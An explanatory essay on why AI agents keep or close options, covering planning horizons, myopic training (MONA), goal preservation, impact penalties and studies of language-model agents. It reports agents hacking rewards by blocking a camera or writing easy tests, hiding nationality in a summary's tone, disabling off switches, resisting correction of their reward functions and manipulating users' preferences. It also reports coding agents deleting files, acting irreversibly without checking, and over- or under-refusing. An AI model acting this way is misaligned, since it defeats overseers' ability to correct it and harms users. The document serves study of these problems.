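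Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but it keeps the episode going and so preserves the chance of a second reward, much as disabling an off switch would. In the experiments, agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while a fully myopic agent with accurate approval delivered one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

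A language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself showed a similar pattern. It received one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests, which earned high rewards later but led to poor programs. MONA used the same two rewards, but the model did not learn to write worse tests to earn more at the next step. It earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of tests.

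*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents for long tasks, describes supervision of individual steps as a central problem in training them, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. But an agent that receives a reward at every step may still maximise the total, so rewarding individual steps is not enough to make it myopic. The agents that learned to cheat in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments also received rewards for individual steps.

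The approval must also not depend on the actual results of the agent's action. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of the summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy used this information. If an overseer waits for the final reward and uses it as the approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent again has a reason to block the camera.

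Good approval may be hard to produce in practice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compares results from the original project with approval from simple learned classifiers:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

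The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. The result also comes from a single small test that used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath suggests that longer training could either improve performance or bring back the cheating.

Even with good approval, MONA does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. An agent can still do something harmful in a single step or try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA also removes only the incentive that training would create, so an agent that has long-term aims for some other reason might still pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it mainly for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

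MONA's main drawback is that it limits the agent's foresight to what the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which expert players first took for a mistake and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. It would also have no reason to preserve an option whose future value the overseer had missed, and would give it up for any immediate gain.

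## Whether the agent judges the future by its present goal or its later one

An agent that looks far enough ahead may foresee that its goal will change. Whether it then keeps options open for the new goal depends on whether it judges the outcome by its present goal or the new one.

Suppose an agent wants to be in room A, but there is a 30% chance it will later want room B instead. The room it wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The agent can keep both rooms open and choose later, or lock itself into A today.

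| The agent judges the outcome by | Keep both open | Lock in A |
|---|---|---|
| The goal it will have later | 1 | 0.7 |
| Its present goal | 0.7 | 1 |

If the agent judges the future by its later goal, keeping both rooms open always gets it the room it wants, while locking in A leaves it in the wrong room 30% of the time. It should therefore give up as much as 0.3 to keep B available. If it judges by its present goal, it should give up as much as 0.3 to get rid of B, because leaving B open creates a 30% chance that it will walk away from A.

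Making the agent less sure of its future goal makes the choice matter more, and shortening its horizon makes the choice matter less, but neither changes which option it prefers. If the chance of a change were 60%, the agent would give up as much as 0.6 in value to keep B available or to remove it, depending on which goal it judges by. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a choice ten steps away, a difference of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.1. An agent could also compromise by giving a weight w to its later goal and 1 − w to its present one. Keeping both options open is then worth 0.7 + 0.3w and locking in A is worth 1 − 0.3w, so the agent should keep B only if w is more than 1/2, however likely the change is.

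Kreps's diner, who picks a menu to suit whatever they will feel like eating, judges by the later goal. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), by the economist Robert Strotz, describes the opposite case. Someone who expects to abandon their present plan may restrict their future choices so that they have to stick to it.

### Learning a goal, changing it and losing it

Three agents could all say that they have a 30% chance of pursuing B later, and mean different things by it.

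One agent is an assistant that doesn't know which room its owner wants. It thinks A is more likely and expects to find out. Its goal is always to get the owner the right room, so learning that the owner wants B changes only its beliefs. Keeping both rooms open is worth 1 by both its present goal and its later one, because they are the same.

Another assistant knows that its owner wants A but thinks the owner may later want B instead. It wants to serve whatever the owner wants at the time, so it endorses the switch to B in advance and should also keep B open. But the owner's future preference is not yet settled, and the assistant may be able to influence it.

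The last agent wants A and expects a fault or tampering to make it want B. It does not endorse the change, so it should lock in A. People sometimes treat their own future preferences this way. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food because of her health problems. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food.

Goal uncertainty therefore gives an agent reason to keep options open when it is learning what its goal has been, or when it endorses the goal it expects to adopt. It gives the agent reason to commit when it expects a change it does not endorse. An agent may face both kinds of change at once. If there is a 20% chance that it will learn B was right and a 10% chance that tampering will make it want B, keeping both options open is worth 0.9 and locking in A is worth 0.8, so it should leave B open despite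 the risk of tampering.

Uncertainty about facts can also stop an agent from closing options against its later self. Suppose the agent does not endorse the change in its goal, but there is a 20% chance that A will turn out to be useless. In that case, B would be worth 1 even by its present goal. Locking in A is worth 0.8. Keeping both rooms open is worth 0.76, because there is a 70% chance that the agent's goal stays the same and it chooses well, and a 30% chance that it goes to B, which is right only one time in five. If the chance that A is useless exceeds about 23%, the agent should keep both rooms open.

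### Protecting the goal instead

In that example, the agent would do even better if it could stop its goal from changing. It could then keep both rooms open, learn whether A was any good and get 1 for certain. So an agent that judges by its present goal may value open options highly, provided it will still have that goal when it chooses among them.

A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, which Omohundro and Bostrom both include among the things most intelligent agents will seek. Gallow is sceptical of much of the instrumental convergence thesis, but agrees that even randomly chosen desires would make an agent somewhat more likely to choose to preserve them.

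*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it rewrites itself only when the new version scores strictly higher by its present one. Such an agent will not change its discount rate either, so a farsighted one would also keep its long planning horizon.

The earlier proof showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that essentially all optimal policies do. This result requires the agent to foresee how a modification would affect its later behaviour and to judge the results by its present utility function.

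In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. If the agent judges the future by whichever utility function it will have at the time, submitting the command is its best move. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives it a total of 10, the highest possible, and its only remaining concern is to stop anyone from undoing the change. An agent that judges by its present function would see harm in the command only if it foresaw that it would stop playing good chess. If it assumed that it would play just as well afterwards, it might submit the command too.

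*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls it an elegant solution for agents to simulate the likely future and evaluate it by their current or initial reward function. But an agent with the wrong goal will protect that goal too. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area, gaining 1 reward for each diamond there and losing 1 for each rock. Suppose the designers realise that they wanted rocks and prepare to correct the reward function. An agent that judges by its present function and foresees the correction has reason to block it, because the correction would lead the agent to fill the goal area with rocks, which its present function penalises.

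They also describe an agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present reward function, even when that function is about to change. It has no reason to block the correction, because it plans as if the correction will make no difference. The same lack of foresight that could ruin the chess player makes this agent easier to correct. But it can also lead the agent to waste effort on long projects that it will drop once it is corrected.

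*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gets a similar result by compensating the agent for the change in its reward function. The agent acts optimally for one function up to a chosen time and for another afterwards. Before the change, it values the future as if it would keep pursuing the first function optimally.

In the room example, both of these agents value keeping the rooms open at 1 and locking in A at 1. They wouldn't give up anything either to shut B out or to keep it available, so a single coin would be enough to make them lock the door. A designer who plans to change such an agent's goal can't count on it to preserve what the new goal will need.

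### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that when an agent gives up a goal, it does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

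A robot has the goal of delivering a parcel tomorrow, but the goal will lapse overnight unless the robot presses a button this evening. It doesn't press the button, and nobody delivers the parcel. According to the timing argument, the robot is not irrational at either time. This evening it still has the goal but has not yet failed to deliver the parcel, and by tomorrow, when the parcel goes undelivered, it will no longer have the goal.

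A natural objection is that the robot is irrational this evening, because it wants to deliver the parcel and knows it must press the button to do so, but doesn't press it. Defenders of the argument answer that keeping a goal differs from other means of achieving it. If the robot threw away its van keys, it would wake up with a goal it could not achieve, but if it lets the goal lapse, it wakes up with no unachieved goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and claim only that abandoning it breaks no rule of means-rationality.

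The two sides judge the parcel by different goals. It is a failure by this evening's goal but doesn't matter by tomorrow's. In the formal models where agents protect their goals, the agent scores the whole future by its present utility function. A robot that does this gives 1 to pressing the button and 0 to letting the goal lapse, so it presses the button, whether or not we would call the alternative irrational. If it instead scored each moment by the goal it had at that moment, it would tolerate a change of goal and, like the chess player, even look for a goal that was easier to satisfy.

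The timing argument depends on an agent in between, one that doesn't mind failing at goals it has given up but doesn't seek out easy goals either. Some critics take this agent to be myopic, since a robot that cared only about this evening would have no reason to press the button. Defenders reply that the robot can foresee tomorrow's failure. Other critics doubt that an agent has a goal for tomorrow if, this evening, it doesn't mind that nobody will achieve that goal.

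I find no way to rule such an agent out by definition alone.

Even if such agents are possible, training may instead produce agents that judge the whole future by what they want now. Unlike the robot that lets its goal lapse, these agents would have reason to lock room B against their later selves. So the objection weakens the prediction that any intelligent agent will guard its goal simply because it is rational, but it does not show that AI agents won't guard theirs.

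### When people's preferences change

The same choice arises when an AI system serves a person whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system, using examples in which the system can influence what the person wants.

In one example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Under his original preferences, each exposure is worth −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences. The table shows the best policy over ten steps if Bob starts with his original preferences and values being left alone at 0.

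| Objective | How the system judges each step | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By Bob's preferences at that step | Always exposes him |
| Final reward | By his preferences at the end | Always exposes him |
| Initial reward | By his preferences at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone |
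| Constrained real-time reward | By his preferences at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By his current preferences, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | By whichever preferences the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | By all the preferences he could have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Leaves him alone |

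Under real-time reward, the system accepts a loss of 100 at the first step to gain 100 at each of the next nine. Under final reward, it would expose Bob even if it had only one step, because he would become a conspiracy theorist and approve of having been exposed.

The objectives that leave Bob alone here have other problems. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that uses his initial preferences will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he recovers. Judging by initial preferences can also lead a system to change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

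ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious of the eight objectives. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could have. It then picks a policy that it can't improve under one set without making it worse under another. In many situations, this leaves the system unable to act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

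ParetoUD also protects options only when doing nothing would keep them open. In the room example, it forbids the system from locking the door to B, because that would be worse by the goal of reaching B. But if the door were swinging shut by itself, ParetoUD would forbid the system from holding it open, because that would be worse by the goal of reaching A.

We can't decide which changes to endorse from the mathematics alone. If Bob hated his first exercise class and loved all the later ones, the numbers could be the same, but many people would want the system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable.

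### Steering towards an easy goal

A system that judges by later preferences has reason to make those preferences easy to satisfy. In another version of the story about Alice, her assistant learns during training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it helps her feel comfortable with her unhealthy diet. In the end she is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

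Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, the person can change once, permanently. A system that maximises real-time reward will bring the change about if its horizon is long enough and the average reward after the change would be higher than any it could achieve without it. With discounting, influencing Bob is worth −100 now and 100 at every later step, so the system will influence him if the discount factor is above 0.5, the same threshold at which the working robot disabled its off switch.

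They suggest that the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. The model may then learn to win approval by flattering them or hiding information.

An agent that can influence its later goal also loses its reason to keep options open. The agent with two rooms wanted to keep B available because it might later want B. If it can control what it will want, it can commit permanently to A, make sure it keeps wanting A, and still score 1 by its later goal. If entering either room takes effort that lowers its score by 0.2, it can do better by making itself want to stay in the hall, and then it has no use for either room.

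An agent learning a goal that is already settled does not have this incentive. It can't change which room its owner wanted, and misleading itself would only send it to the wrong one. But this holds only if the agent's actions can't affect the goal. If designers define the goal as whatever the owner says when asked, the agent can gain by influencing what the owner says.

The grid of rocks and diamonds, for example, contains three rocks and one diamond. Suppose the agent can deliver them all and gets a reward of 1 for each object of the kind its user names. If the user is equally likely to name either kind, waiting for an honest answer is worth 2 on average, while persuading the user to say "rocks" is worth 3. Everitt and colleagues describe a more direct version, in which an agent that should be learning which kind to collect changes its own reward function and avoids having it corrected.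 In both cases, the agent has reason to settle the question itself before the user can answer it.

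## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers have tested parts of this theory in small simulated worlds and, more recently, on agents built from large language models. The simulated agents often keep options open when, according to the theory, they should, although in most cases their designers rewarded them for it. Language-model agents are harder to interpret, because a model may pause before an irreversible action without evaluating its future options.

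### Waiting to learn a box's colour

The most direct demonstration is the 2023 Agency Challenge entry *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, which argues that an agent has reason to keep options open if its uncertainty about its goal will shrink. The paper illustrates this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In this version, each box has to go on a target of its own colour. In half of the games, the agent sees the colours from the start. In the rest, some boxes look purple and show their true colours only after two steps.

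The author trained a small agent by reinforcement learning and published an animation of it playing. When the agent faces a purple box, it stops and waits for the colour to appear before pushing it. The author describes no other changes to the game, so the agent apparently had no separate reward for keeping options open. It waited because that helped it put the box in the right place.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose a box is equally likely to be any of three colours, and pushing it commits it permanently to one target. The right target is worth 1 and the others nothing. Pushing now is worth 1/3 and waiting two steps is worth γ², so the agent should wait if γ is above about 0.58. The animation shows that an agent can learn to wait, but the write-up includes no tests of other discount factors and gives no figures for how often the agent waited or succeeded.

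A second example in the entry shows the difference between useful and useless options. A helper has five steps to push a box to where a person can use it. Pushing it into a large room gives the person eight places to put it, while pushing it into a corridor gives only two or three, but these include the targets. A helper that counted options would choose the room, and the person could never finish the puzzle. The author moved the pieces by hand, so the example explains the argument but doesn't test an agent.

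### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

Earlier experiments built concern for other goals into the agent's reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced AUP, the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues later adapted. It is meant for cases like the factory robot, whose designers can correct its reward function but not the damage it has already done. The agent is certain of its goal, so the penalty has to provide the reason to keep options open that uncertainty would otherwise provide.

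The designers give the agent a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones. Writing Qᵢ for the total discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary function i, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ again means doing nothing. The fraction is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, as a share of the ability it would have had if it had done nothing. Gains count as well as losses, unlike in the penalty that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used.

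In the crate test, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal square. The shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck. An agent with no penalty took that route. It had a fixed goal and could plan far enough ahead to reach it, but the crate had no effect on its reward. With the penalty set to λ = 0.67 and 30 auxiliary goals, the agent took a longer route that left the crate retrievable, and five auxiliary goals were enough to get this result. These goals were random numbers attached to the grid's states, not designed with the crate in mind.

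The penalty has to be the right strength. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so finishing always incurs a penalty of λ. At λ = 0.67 the agent keeps 0.33 of its reward for finishing, and at any λ above 1 it does better by never finishing.

Turner and colleagues also varied the discount factor and found that the agent did best in the crate test at about 0.996, an effective planning horizon of 250 steps. At low values, the penalty discouraged the agent from moving at all. Suppose an auxiliary goal counts only the reward of the next square. Taking a step then replaces one random number between 0 and 1 with another, and two such numbers differ by 1/3 on average. That is two-thirds of their average size, so at λ = 0.67 each step would incur a penalty of about 0.45, more than the reward the agent keeps for finishing. A single step hardly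 affects a farsighted goal, because the agent can walk back, but a crate that nobody can move again does affect it.

Performance also fell as the discount factor approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary values becoming harder to learn, so the drop isn't evidence that looking too far ahead makes an agent careless. The test also can't isolate the effect of the agent's own planning horizon, because the main task and the auxiliary goals shared the same discount factor.

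In another test, an off switch ended the episode after two steps unless the agent disabled it, so the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The best outcome was for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach its goal.

| Penalty | Crate stays retrievable | Off switch left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Losses of ability only, looking nine steps ahead | Yes | No |
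| Gains and losses, looking one step ahead | Yes | No |
| Gains and losses, looking nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes |

An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty for losses doesn't discourage it. A penalty that counts gains does, but only if the agent compares outcomes far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is tiny. If the agent compares outcomes after nine steps instead, it is running in one case and off in the other, so the penalty is large.

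In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI research, Turner recalled that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for why preserving random goals should protect the right one, and that he wrote the later paper on power to find out. He also mentioned follow-up work in larger environments, where a single auxiliary goal was enough. But he had become less hopeful that limiting an agent's impact could make very capable AI safe, partly because competing companies would be tempted to loosen the limit.

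### Taking someone's lunch to keep it available

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used a reward instead of a penalty. Their agent has a present task and may afterwards receive another in the same environment. It doesn't know what that task will be, so it gets a bonus for being able to do many possible ones:

bonus = β × D × average of γᴺ

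N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a possible future task, and the average covers all possible future tasks. A task the agent can no longer complete counts as zero in the average. β sets how much weight future tasks get. D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last.

They compared this with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode once the agents had finished learning:

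| Bonus | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Effects in a two-box puzzle | Food taken from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Can return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return bonus failed in the box test because the agent had to push the box to reach its goal, and any push made the exact starting state unreachable. Since the agent would lose the bonus whatever it did, it took the shortest route, which wedged the box in the corner. The future-task agent pushed the box to the side, where it could still move the box later. Most useful work changes something permanently, so an agent needs a reason to limit the damage even after it has made one irreversible change.

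These figures come from exact calculations, which are practical only in very small worlds. When Krakovna and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the bonus, the agent still caused 0.22 unwanted effects per episode in the box test. In a three-box puzzle too large for the exact method, the estimated bonus reduced unwanted effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode.

The last column of the table shows a new problem. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi, but once the person has eaten it, the agent can't do any future task that needs it. The future-task agent therefore took extra steps to remove the dish from the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive.

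A longer planning horizon makes it worse. In a simplified version of the problem, the next task requires either that the food is still there or that it is gone. If the agent lets the person eat, it can never do the first task. If it holds the food back, it can still do the second, one step later. Write p for the probability that the next task needs the food. From the condition that Krakovna and colleagues derive, the agent interferes if

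p > (1 − γ)(1 − p)

At γ = 0.5, the agent takes the food if p, the chance that it will need the food, is above 33%. The threshold falls to about 9% at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. A very farsighted agent loses so little by waiting that almost any chance of needing the food justifies taking it. When the agent is uncertain about its next task and has a long horizon, it therefore takes the person's lunch for the same reason that it protects the vase.

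Krakovna and colleagues remove the interference incentive by comparing the agent's position with the position it would be in if it had done nothing. The agent gets no bonus for a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this eliminates the incentive in deterministic environments.

The comparison depends on when "doing nothing" starts. AUP restarts it at every step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the store, knowing that wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing further, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Starting from the beginning of the episode solves this, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never opened the door.

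But measuring from the beginning can also make an agent undo its own work. In one of the 2019 tests, Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. Agents that measured from the beginning collected the reward, then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without them. When AXRP asked Turner about the door example, he said he didn't yet know a clean way to get the benefits of the step-by-step comparison without this failure.

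### How the horizon changes which positions are useful

The discount factor also affects where an agent has the most options. Researchers have calculated POWER, the average value of a position across many random goals, for every square of a small maze. At a discount factor of 0.01, junctions scored highest, followed by corridors and then dead ends, and their location in the maze made little difference. At 0.99, a few squares near the centre of the maze scored highest.

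The formula for the best of n rooms reproduces the short-sighted ranking. An agent that counts only its next step can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. It has two choices at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so its best next reward averages 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively. A farsighted agent can reach every square eventually, so the value of its position depends on how long that takes. One junction in the maze was at least ten steps from a far corner, while a more central one was no more than seven steps from any square. The two scored about the same at the low discount factor, but the central one scored higher at 0.99.

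This doesn't mean a farsighted agent would give up much to stand in the centre. The colours on each map run from that maze's lowest score to its highest, which makes small differences look large. A farsighted agent loses very little power by taking a step it can undo, so in an open maze it should care far more about a door that locks than about which square it stands on.

In related experiments with two agents on one grid, agents whose final goals did not conflict still competed, on average, for useful positions. As in the sushi test, keeping one agent's options open can leave another worse off.

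A longer horizon can also give an agent a reason to survive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that have a limited budget and must stop if it runs out. In one example, the best policy includes a risky action when the horizon is 100 steps but not when it is 200. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, and survival is only a means to it. The paper points out that if people care about a longer period than the agent plans for, it may take risks they would not want.

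### What language-model agents do when a request is ambiguous

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a search function or a command that deletes a file. It rarely has a reward function that we can read, so researchers have to infer what it values from what it does.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what agents do when they can't tell which outcome the user wants. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations in that name. The tool's description warns that a cancellation is permanent. Across 16 tasks of this kind, the researchers varied what the agent's search revealed about the second match. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The last column gives the range for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, which the researchers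 tested separately from 36 earlier agents.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that there may be others | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models' choices mostly matched the option value formula. They canceled the reservation when there was only one match. When the search count showed a second, they looked it up and canceled neither. Earlier agents often canceled even when the count showed that they might have the wrong reservation. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked separately, so many had the information but didn't use it.

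Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't tell whether there is one match or two, it will act before asking its first question equally often in both cases. To show what this can lead to, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of customer-service agents. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first and nothing hinted at a second match, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models they tried did so in about a fifth.

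More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more careful when there was a second record to check. At low reasoning effort, it opened that record in fewer than 10% of runs. At high effort, it did so in more than 90% and went ahead with the action in fewer than 5%. When there was only one match, it still acted nearly every time. We would expect this if the model were working out whether a question could change its choice, although more reasoning might also just make it more likely to follow a rule about checking.

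Adding an instruction had a less selective effect. Zhao and colleagues told agents to ask before any consequential action if the user's description fitted more than one record. When the count was two, this reduced the share of earlier agents' runs that ended in action from 54% to 9%. But most of the agents also became much less willing to act when only one record matched and there was nothing to clarify.

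### When an action can be undone

Making an action reversible is a better test of whether an agent values keeping options open. An agent that hesitates because an action would close an option should hesitate less when the action can be undone. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a version of the task in which the tool's description said the action could be undone and a restore tool was available. Agents that had previously held back acted more often.

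This result fits the theory, but a simpler explanation could also account for it. The action was originally described as permanent and impossible to undo. A model trained to be cautious when it encounters such words would also become less cautious when they were removed, whether or not it compared future outcomes.

The agents' behavior after acting counts against the more flattering explanation. An undo tool is useful only if someone discovers the mistake. Twelve of the 13 agents acted when the search counted two matches, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. They relied on the action being reversible but often didn't give the user the information needed to reverse it.

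*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that agents adjust their caution to the consequences. The study tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task the agent should complete and another version with a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that meant the agent should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back from 59.1% of the others.

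About half of the tasks required the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The rest asked only for information. Models held back correctly in 58.5% of the cases that involved a change and 61.8% of the information cases, and seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task involved a change. We would expect the opposite pattern from an agent that valued keeping options open. This is only an indirect test of reversibility, since people can undo some changes, but it suggests that the effects of an action had little influence on whether the models held back.

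In one task, an agent must cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Checking first would have taken almost no effort and kept the original flight available.

### Foresight, training and instructions

Liu and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at holding back, which suggests that keeping options open doesn't come automatically with intelligence. A model that could complete one version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly from the other version. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. Differences in training could explain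 why the families diverged, but the comparison doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

Some caution comes directly from instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that tells a coding agent to consider how reversible its actions are. The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but must check with the user before deleting files or overwriting published work. It should also investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work.

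The reasoning in this prompt is sound, but it comes from the designer, so an agent that follows the prompt will spare a file even if it gives no weight to anyone wanting the file later. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that most agents had a strong "compulsion to act" and needed specific instructions to overcome it. Telling agents explicitly that they could quit a task made them safer with little loss of usefulness.

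Agents can also close off options that would have been easy to keep. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), researchers asked four coding agents to tidy up a project, and three destroyed a file called .env.old, which, judging by its name, was an old copy of the project's settings. Keeping it would have taken up almost no space. An agent that saw even a small chance that the owner would want the file again should have kept it or asked first.

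In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the worst of the coding agents tested modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of these, 39% involved deletion, and some agents wiped entire drives. Because people tend to report disasters, these reports are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

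Asking questions also doesn't prove that an agent is weighing its options. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems in which the user might have any of several goals. If one action suits all of them, the model should take it. For example, if a user may want either the earliest meeting or the one with the shortest journey, and the same meeting is both, asking which they prefer can't change the choice, so the answer has no option value. Models could often recognise when they needed to ask, but they also intervened when an action was already justified. An agent that calculated option value correctly would not make this mistake, but a habit of asking whenever a request looks uncertain would produce it.

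An agent's behaviour can also be misleading evidence of its motives. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how agents in small grid worlds represented their situation and valued each action. The model's internals often encoded this information more reliably than its behaviour reflected it. An agent that closes off a valuable option may therefore have represented the option's value correctly but failed to act on it.

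### How far ahead language models look

A few studies have measured how language models treat the future, but not yet whether this affects which options they keep open. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare states that could lead to one another. Larger models' preferences better fit the idea that a state is valuable because of where it leads. When the researchers replaced realistic probabilities of moving between states with unrealistic ones, this pattern disappeared, which suggests that the models were using knowledge of cause and effect. But the models were only answering questions about hypothetical states, and they may not act on the preferences they expressed.

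The same research found that GPT-4o, now an old model, discounted delayed money hyperbolically, so each extra step of delay mattered less than the one before. Gabaix and Laibson derive the same shape for a perfectly patient decision maker with noisy forecasts, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the model cared less about the future or was only less sure of it.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) located a preference about time inside a language model and shifted it in both directions by changing the model's internal activity. In principle, researchers could use this method to make the same agent more or less patient and see whether this changes which options it keeps open.

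A simpler approach is to change the time frame in the instructions. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated business and maximise its cash. In one experiment, it shortened the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of the usual length, and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. Even over this shorter period, none of the models finished with more money than it started with. This result doesn't show whether the agents gave up long-term options because they had less time to use them.

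METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Unlike a planning horizon, this measures the model's ability rather than how much weight it gives to the future. A model could complete a task that takes a person 16 hours while giving no weight to anything that happens afterwards, or fail at a ten-minute task despite caring a great deal about next year.

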